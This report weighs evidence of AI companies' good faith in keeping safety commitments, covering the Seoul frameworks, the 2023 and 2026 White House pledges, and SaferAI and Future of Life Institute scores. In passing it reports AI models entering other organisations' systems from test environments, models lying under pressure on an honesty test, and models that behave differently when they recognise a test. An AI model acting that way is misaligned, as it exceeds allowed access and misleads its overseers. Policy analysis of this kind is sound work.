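# What should count as evidence of good-faith progress on AI safety commitments

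## What safety commitments are and what evidence about them must show

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to do something specific to reduce serious risk from its models, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release or guarding the files that make up the model against theft. Companies began making these promises to governments in 2023, and most have kept theirs only in part. In July 2026, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the latest grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that scores AI companies on safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful.

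Partial compliance is hard to interpret from outside because a company that has done half the work may still be making progress or may have gone as far as it intends to. The difference matters most to a regulator considering forbearance, which is a decision not to penalise a known shortfall for a time. Extra time lets a company that is still making progress finish the work, but a company that has stopped will let the time pass and ask for more.

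### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies now make most of these promises in safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The central part of a framework is the threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the company must act, usually by adding safeguards (measures that reduce risk from a model, such as access limits, monitoring or better security for the model's files). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls these conditional promises "if-then commitments". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea, quotes an example from Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025. If a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background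 to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to upgrade its protections.

The promise to publish such documents dates from 21 May 2024, when an international AI summit opened in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company committed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies were to state their risk thresholds, explain how they had chosen them and describe how they would keep risks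 below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

The commitments were voluntary, and a company's approach "may evolve", provided that the company explains its reasons in public. Thresholds could take several forms, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a standard that outsiders can use.

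xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a useful example of how this went. On 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, xAI (2025) put out a draft framework. It was to apply only to future models "not currently in development", so to none that anyone could use at the time. The draft named real tests, among them one of practical virology and one of hacking skill, but gave the thresholds as "X%", with a possible figure in brackets after each. Nobody can breach a threshold of X%. xAI planned an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the date passed without one. In July the company released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that is customary in the industry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

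The next version from xAI (2025) was dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline, and set numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Some of the other wording had become looser. In the draft, the first potential step against an imminent disaster began "We would immediately notify" law enforcement, but the August version said xAI "may" do this if it found it warranted. This record could fit a company that was slowly making progress or a reluctant one doing the minimum.

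There are similar doubts about the other signatories. Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed ten of the original sixteen as having published a framework, counting xAI's draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices, and four had published nothing of the kind. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also assessed the contents and found that only six of the sixteen had fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave no company a grade above B-minus. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted the same twelve frameworks as in the spring, two of them from later signatories.

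### Four reasons for doing only part

A company may remain only partly compliant for broadly four reasons. The work may take time, the company may be unable to do it, or the company and its critics may read the promise differently. The company may also be stalling, which means doing enough to keep extra time or goodwill without intending to finish.

Chayes and Chayes argued in *On compliance* (1993) that states mostly intend to keep their treaties, and attributed their failures to unclear language, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. Other scholars objected that states may comply so often because treaties require so little of them. Both views are useful for judging AI companies, since a regulator who always assumes honest difficulty will be easy to exploit, but always assuming stalling would punish companies for attempting hard things.

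When the work takes time, there is usually evidence of progress, such as new hires, drafts that become final versions, and tests run on one model and then the next. A regulator can ask for milestones, which are dated intermediate results that an outsider can check. xAI's record partly fits this reason, because the second version did arrive and filled in some of the blanks.

Inability is harder to judge because the technical obstacles are real. xAI wrote in its August framework that robust evaluation for loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes its developers' direction, "remains challenging" for itself and its peers, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report the same problem across the industry. But a company can also use a real obstacle as an excuse, so one check is whether comparable companies have managed the task. Cohere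 and Magic published frameworks even though neither is a very large company, so inability is a poor explanation for a signatory that published none. It is a much better explanation for a company that cannot yet measure deception reliably. More time alone may do little for that company, which needs better science or a narrower promise that it can keep in the meantime.

The same commitment can be interpreted very differently, as happened after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google and the other Seoul signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations. TIME reported that Google published a brief safety document 22 days after the release and detailed test results on 28 April. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A senior Google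 manager had earlier said the report was missing because the release was "experimental", although by then Google had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

That is a strained use of the word, but the Seoul text sets no date for the public report and does not define deployment, so Google's reading is at least possible. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter's signatories asked the company to define deployment from then on as the point when the public gets access. Google's response to that request is probably better evidence of its intentions than anything in the argument over the past release, because a company that misunderstood a promise has little reason to resist a clearer one.

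Companies don't announce that they are stalling, so an observer has to infer it from their conduct, and there is little evidence to go on. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard exists for external audits (examinations by an outside body with access to non-public information). They also list as an open gap what obstacles companies face in fully keeping their commitments, which an observer would need to know to tell the four reasons apart.

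### How the law detects going through the motions

Good faith is an honest intention to fulfil a commitment, shown by reasonable efforts to do so. AI regulation already uses the idea. The European Union presumed for a year that companies were acting in good faith, and California's frontier AI law has a good-faith exception. US labour boards have far more experience with the idea, having tried since the 1930s to identify people who comply only in appearance.

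An American employer has a legal duty to bargain in good faith with its workers' union, but no duty to agree to anything. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the duty, explains in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that employers may "bargain hard" as long as they sincerely seek an agreement. They may not engage in surface bargaining, which means meeting and exchanging proposals with no intention of reaching a deal. An employer that bargains hard and one that only pretends to bargain may hold the same number of meetings and both reach no contract, so the board cannot judge good faith by the result.

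In labour law, whether an employer bargained in good faith is judged by its whole course of conduct. The ALRB, the board that handles farm labour disputes in California, applied this test in a 1980 decision. It asked whether the employer had negotiated with "a bona fide intent to reach an agreement", a phrase from a 1937 federal case, and considered the employer's conduct both at and away from the bargaining table. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1964) wrote of "subtle and elusive factors" that give a true picture only when viewed together. The judges held that a few acts or remarks in the wrong spirit do not undo good faith if the conduct as a whole supports it, and they cleared the employer. Another appeals court upheld a finding of bad faith because the facts together were enough to support it, though no single fact would have been.

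The NLRB gives some conduct more weight than the rest. In one case it relied on proposals "not designed to reach agreement", including a pay cut of about 5 percent for most of the workers in one union. When surface bargaining is extreme, the board can make the employer repay what the union spent on negotiating. Some failures, such as refusing to hand over relevant information or failing to meet at reasonable intervals, are violations under the board's guidance whatever the employer intended.

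Good faith is still hard to judge. *NLRB Employer's Hard Bargaining Proposals*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes a case in which an administrative judge found bad faith and a majority of the board overturned the finding. In a second case, described in Proskauer's *NLRB Upholds Employer's Bargaining and Demotions Post-Impasse as Lawful*, the board faulted the judge for looking at only part of the bargaining. These specialists had witnesses and a full record, while an outside observer of an AI company usually has a few PDFs and a press statement. Some labour lawyers would stop trying to determine intentions and enforce only duties that anyone can check, such as giving notice and supplying information. That may go too far for AI, where a company can fulfil many small duties and neglect the one that matters. But it is a good argument for basing the record on checkable acts as far as possible.

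### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

Evidence of good faith counts to the extent that it is likelier under good faith than under stalling. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this exactly:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the company is acting in good faith divided by the probability that it is stalling, before the new evidence. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance of each. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is acting in good faith, divided by its probability if the company is stalling. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. The updated probability of good faith is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

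The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. They show how differently various kinds of evidence can shift the odds. Each row starts from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability under good faith | Probability under stalling | Likelihood ratio | Chance of good faith afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a framework | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
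| Company publishes no framework | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Company meets a checked milestone on time | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Company misses one milestone | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Company misses two independent milestones | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 12% |

Publishing a framework should barely change the estimate of a company's good faith, because publishing takes little effort and earns goodwill, so a stalling company would almost certainly do it too. Failing to publish is much more informative, because even stalling companies usually publish. Once a law requires a framework, publishing one becomes weaker evidence still, since honest and stalling companies both have a strong reason to comply and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. For example, xAI says that the version it issued on 30 December 2025 complies with California's new law (xAI, 2025), and it has updated the framework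 since, most recently in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

The milestone has a ratio of 3.5 only because somebody checks it. If the company merely announced that it had met the milestone, and a stalling company would make the same announcement 60% of the time, the ratio would drop to 0.70 divided by 0.60. The estimate would then rise from 50% to only about 54%, hardly better than for publishing a framework. Most of the value of an external audit comes from raising the estimate from 54% to 78%.

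One missed deadline counts against a company but does not show that the company is dishonest, since we assume here that honest companies miss three deadlines in ten. If the outcomes are independent, one miss and one success leave the estimated probability that a company is honest at about 57%. A company whose good record starts it at 80% falls to 60% after a single miss. Under these numbers, a regulator who lost all patience at the first missed deadline would be wrong about a fair number of honest companies. After a second independent miss, the case for patience is weak.

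The 12% in the last row assumes that the two misses are independent. It comes from multiplying the ratio for one miss by itself, which is valid only if, once we know whether the company is honest, the first miss doesn't change the probability of the second. Often it does. Suppose a company promises two external audits, one of its security and one of its testing, and misses both because the only qualified auditor has no free staff. Given the first miss, the second was likely whatever the company intended, say 80% under good faith and 90% under stalling. The second ratio is then 0.89, and the estimate falls only from 27% to 25%. If one cause makes the second miss certain, the second miss doesn't change the estimate.

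Before counting missed commitments, an observer should ask what caused them. If xAI's late framework and the missing report on Grok 4 both came from an overstretched safety team, they are closer to one failure than to two. But the company decides how large that team is, so whether it hired anyone afterwards would also be evidence. Sources can overlap too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, states that six signatories fully met the Seoul commitments, four partly complied and six fell short. Those figures come from The Midas Project's tracker, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

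The ratio is limited when it compares only two hypotheses, because "good faith" covers companies that need time, companies that cannot do the work and companies that understood the promise differently. A company that honestly cannot do the work will miss its milestones about as often as one that is stalling, so missed dates alone cannot separate them. Other evidence might, such as whether the company reported the problem before or after the deadline, whether it can show failed attempts, and whether it accepts a narrower promise with a date attached.

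### Good faith and adequate safety

A company can keep its promises in good faith and still release a dangerous model, because the promises were too weak or the science behind them was wrong. International law has long made this distinction, and *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* states that "effectiveness does not follow from compliance". xAI's August framework has a weak promise of this kind, an honesty threshold that a model can pass while lying under pressure 49% of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the framework's thresholds "near-meaningless" and concludes that meeting them is little evidence of safety. That conclusion is hard to dispute for the honesty threshold, at least.

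Even a weak threshold can provide evidence of a company's intentions. The same post quotes xAI's explanation that the honesty results for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework had made no exception for coding models. Adding one after seeing the results is evidence of how xAI treats its own rules when they become inconvenient. It is little evidence of whether the model was dangerous, which it probably was not.

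A regulator has to judge both whether a company is acting in good faith and whether its safeguards are adequate, because the answers call for different actions. If a company's safeguards are too weak for what its model can do, the regulator may have to restrict the model at once, even if the company is sincerely trying to improve them. If a company is stalling but its models are still fairly harmless, the regulator doesn't need to shut anything down, but it has no good reason to give the company another year to meet its commitments.

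## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models, protect them from theft and report on them publicly, but they set no dates. Six companies signed a second White House pledge in September 2026, also without dates. Nine weeks later, the administration met them again and agreed deadlines for five steps. The first three are due on 31 December 2026, so of the two pledges, only the 2023 one has a record to judge so far.

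### Sixteen companies and thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 pledge. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, two years before the paper came out. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

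The pledge had eight parts. The companies would have testers attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and secure their model weights, the files that hold a trained model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also research risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

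Much of the wording was loose. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which, read literally, excluded every model available at the time. xAI's 2025 draft framework had the same gap. The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that they gave no details on how they would decide this.

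To score promises like these, Wang and colleagues split the eight parts into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge and answered yes or no. One indicator comes from the promise to empower "trust and safety teams". A company earned the point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 counted as evidence, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and all four discussed any disagreements.

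The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the pledge itself. If two researchers with the same documents and criteria differ on about a quarter of the pairs, a company and its critics will differ at least as often, and some of those disagreements will be in good faith.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%.

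Some of the points were easy to get. All sixteen companies earned one for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no models that produce sound or images. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without the content-marking part of the pledge, the average across the sixteen companies falls to about 47%.

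The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Their average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its table of results, because Palantir is given zero in the first and full marks in the second. Ten or eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, depending on which Palantir score is used. The overall average is about 53% either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for securing weights, which covered secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

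### What a zero means when only disclosure counts

A zero in this study means that there was not enough public evidence, and a company may have acted without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight parts, on public reporting, required the companies to publish. A company that guards its model weights well has a decent reason not to publish how it does so, since the description would help a thief. Other zeros may have arisen because some signatories hardly develop models of their own, and because Meta lets anyone download some of its most advanced ones.

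Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without showing it. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public, say they favour transparency, and control their own scores by deciding what to publish. On model weights they concede that full openness could undermine security. But at least one company met each of the indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harming themselves.

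That is a good reason to consider the scoring fair, but a weaker reason to treat the scores as a measure of who kept the promise. The results on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, are more useful for that purpose. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company has no security reason to hide one. Eight of the sixteen companies still scored zero on bounties, and the average was 34%. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as fulfilling the pledge, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

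Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference between the two kinds of zero. Suppose 60% of companies with good weight security would publish nothing about it, compared with 95% of companies with poor security. A zero then lowers the probability of good security from 50% to 39%, so it is only weak evidence of poor security. Now suppose only 5% of companies with a working bounty would fail to publicise one, compared with 95% of companies without one. A zero then lowers the probability that the bounty exists from 50% to 5%. An observer can more or less treat the second kind of zero as a broken promise, but the first kind has to be checked by someone inside the company.

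Wang and colleagues also propose a less demanding remedy, in which companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and matched them with its actions. Wang and colleagues call the page promising without endorsing its contents, which seems right. Self-reporting is easy, but it gives critics specific claims to test, which a company with little to show would rather not provide.

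### Whether signing is evidence of anything

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results cannot show whether signing changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledge better. If so, a good part of the 53% reflects things companies would have done anyway.

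Two business scholars, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, made the missing comparison for another industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), they studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association adopted in the late 1980s, a few years after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India had badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members pledged to follow codes of good practice on pollution and safety. During the years studied, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members who ignored the codes. American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners belonged to the association, so King and Lenox could compare the two groups. They found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement among its members, who improved more slowly than non-members.

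On that record, joining a pledge that has no penalty for breaking it should get a likelihood ratio of about 1, or slightly less if the companies keenest to join are the ones that most need to protect their reputations. The chemical case covers only one industry, and its association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so joining was weaker evidence of a firm's intentions than signing an AI pledge might be. Still, it allowed a proper comparison between members and non-members. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI, because no law requires both signatories and non-signatories to publish comparable figures on, say, security breaches or failed safety tests.

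### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the title under which Trump published it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.) All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the six best scorers on that pledge, did not sign the new one.

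The one-page text sets out four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is a set of internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, in training and in use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

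Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. So the companies were promising to fix a problem that had already occurred and become public, which makes the accord more concrete than most of the 2023 pledge.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. On 4 October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to follow up on the accord, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026,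 *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the charter started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the force and runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Another of the force's leaders is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", though the White House said their first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

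### Five steps with dates

The task force and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for the accord. The White House's list of participants includes SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whereas the September reports listed xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five steps. The last two columns of the table below apply the accord's aims to each step.

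| Step | Due | What would show completion | What a company could do in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | A named head, a budget, staff who did not build the controls they check, and power to delay a release | Give existing staff a new title |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, the scope of the work, its access to non-public information and a date for its report | Sign a contract for a narrow review, or relabel a firm that already tests its models |
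| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | A public list of controls, each with a date and a way to check it | Publish general aims with no dates before late 2027 |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | A written standard that a model or a team can fail, and a record of tests against it | Write down current practice and call it the minimum |
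| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Members with no management role, the auditor in the room, and a list of problems with deadlines for fixing them | Hold a short meeting that hears only from management |

The promise of an internal team is probably the easiest to keep in name only, because large AI developers already employ people to work on safety. The more important question is whether anyone has to listen to them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had staff who saw the danger, so it could have claimed to meet this pledge before the incident. It would be reasonable in January to reuse Wang and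 colleagues' earlier test for trust and safety teams, which requires resources or authority as well as a name. Only Google and Inflection passed it in their study.

The auditor is the most valuable item, since an outsider with access could determine what public documents cannot show, such as how well a company guards its weights. But the companies have promised only to hire one by 31 December, with no deadline for starting or finishing the audit. External audits also range in depth from a review of documents to tests inside the company. The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, and by the end of 2024 Wang and colleagues had credited all five of the returning signatories with using outside red-teamers. A company could meet the deadline by extending one of those contracts and announcing it. A regulator should therefore ask for the date of the auditor's first report as soon as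 the company names the auditor, since a company that intends to go through with the audit can easily provide one.

The roadmap is the only step the companies have to announce publicly. For the other four, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose, as they did in 2023. Someone who scored the accord in February by Wang and colleagues' method might have to give zeros to companies that had done everything they promised.

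The standards are due on the same day in January as the board meeting that is to review compliance. An auditor who started at the new year will have had only a month by then, so most committees will have plans to look at and very few results. The commitment to meet is also loosely worded. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee does not meet until March could say that it had aimed for January and kept its word.

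It should not count for much if all six companies are on time at the end of December. They agreed to the dates four weeks ahead and presumably knew what they could manage, so meeting them is about as weak a sign of good faith as publishing a framework. A missed deadline would be more informative, unless several companies missed the auditor date together because there were too few qualified auditors. The controls on the roadmap will be a better test, provided that they have dates too, because they take real work and a company cannot complete them just by signing a document.

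### Self-policing and its critics

The administration's case for a voluntary accord rests partly on the expertise needed to understand AI models. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that law enforcement would "nab" anyone who misused the technology. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump has also vowed not to "stifle" an industry that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution.

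There is also a practical argument for a voluntary accord. Congress is at an impasse on AI, and according to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report. A one-page accord is quick to sign and easy to revise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the document in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

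Critics reply that companies will not restrain themselves for long while they are racing one another and other people bear the harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Some signatories don't think the accord is sufficient either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it "a start".

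Complexity is a good reason to have a company's own engineers build the controls, but it does not justify leaving a missed date without a consequence. The accord provides for outside auditors, so the administration evidently thinks that outsiders can understand enough to check the work. The argument from speed is better. Dates were agreed within ten weeks, whereas the 2023 pledge never had any, and a law with penalties would almost certainly have taken longer. The 2023 record still supports the critics on the main point, because a pledge with no dates, monitoring or penalties produced public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. The accord now has dates and a working group to monitor them, but it still has no penalty.

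The administration therefore has no penalty to hold back if a company is late, so its patience would not strictly be forbearance. It can still threaten a law, since the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into "laws or regulations". The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last of the agreed dates. By then the task force should know which companies have named an auditor, and it can ask each of them when the audit will be finished.

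## Scores for the companies' published safety frameworks

All signatories of the 2023 pledge made the same promises, but each company writes its own safety framework and can make it easy to keep by promising little. Some outsiders therefore grade the frameworks themselves. In 2024, when only a few companies had one, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, and the Future of Life Institute have since published several rounds of scores.

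### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025 SaferAI released *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of all twelve companies that had published a framework. The study adapts its criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. The 2026 revision still scores Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

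The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and the checks that they still work.
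- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Each framework gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

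Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The other seven scored between 18% and 8%, with Cohere last. The median for all twelve was 18%. These percentages don't measure how close a company is to being safe. They are low partly by design, because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have decades of practice.

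A more useful figure for judging good faith is the 54% that a company would score if it adopted every leading practice already in some framework. This is three times the median. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any company had earned on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights.

The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company has 20%. In risk analysis the figures are 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but companies have not adopted them, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, the scores help to show whether a company did only part of what it committed to because it was unable to do more or for some other reason. Eight of the twelve frameworks got zero for an executive in charge of risk, and seven got zero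 for internal audit. Banks have long had both, so a large AI company can hardly attribute their absence to immature science. All twelve frameworks also got zero for stating the risk they accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, but a zero shared by every company is weak evidence about any one company's intentions.

The 54% describes only what companies have written. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may face less pressure to do what they wrote. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third, but recalculating the figure from the published scores without G42 lowers it by only about 1.5 points.

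### How one criterion becomes a score

One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, and a description in words is enough. Meta scored 75% by listing the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale online fraud. xAI was more exact on misuse, giving a limit of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it gave no limit for loss of control and scored 50%. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, and scored 10%.

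This criterion makes up a third of a group on defining the accepted risk. The group counts for 80% of a section on setting it, which counts for 35% of the risk analysis dimension, and that is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the total is therefore:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.023, or 2.3%

Meta's 75% for describing the outcomes it would not accept adds about 1.75 points to its total of 21, and Google's 10% adds about 0.25. That difference of 1.5 points is larger than the gap between their totals, which is about 0.75 points before rounding. Google would have finished ahead of Meta if it had described these outcomes as fully as Meta did. So small differences in rank shouldn't count for much, though the difference between 34% and 8% is too large to come from a few phrases.

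### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The other five are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered.

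Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0.

Anthropic (2.66) got a C+, OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

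The leaders' scores had hardly changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66. OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, so the letter grades alone can make a small change look larger. Companies lower in the ranking moved more. Meta, which issued a new framework in April 2026, rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh as its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65.

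The institute had also changed the test slightly by adding indicators for major safety incidents and military use. Two of the eight reviewers had left and one had joined. xAI did not answer the survey, which is one of the indicators, so part of the drop in its score may be due to that.

### Why Google and Meta change places

For its safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades, so the two sets of scores are only partly independent. Both organizations have graded five companies that have a framework.

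| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks, December 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Index overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | F |

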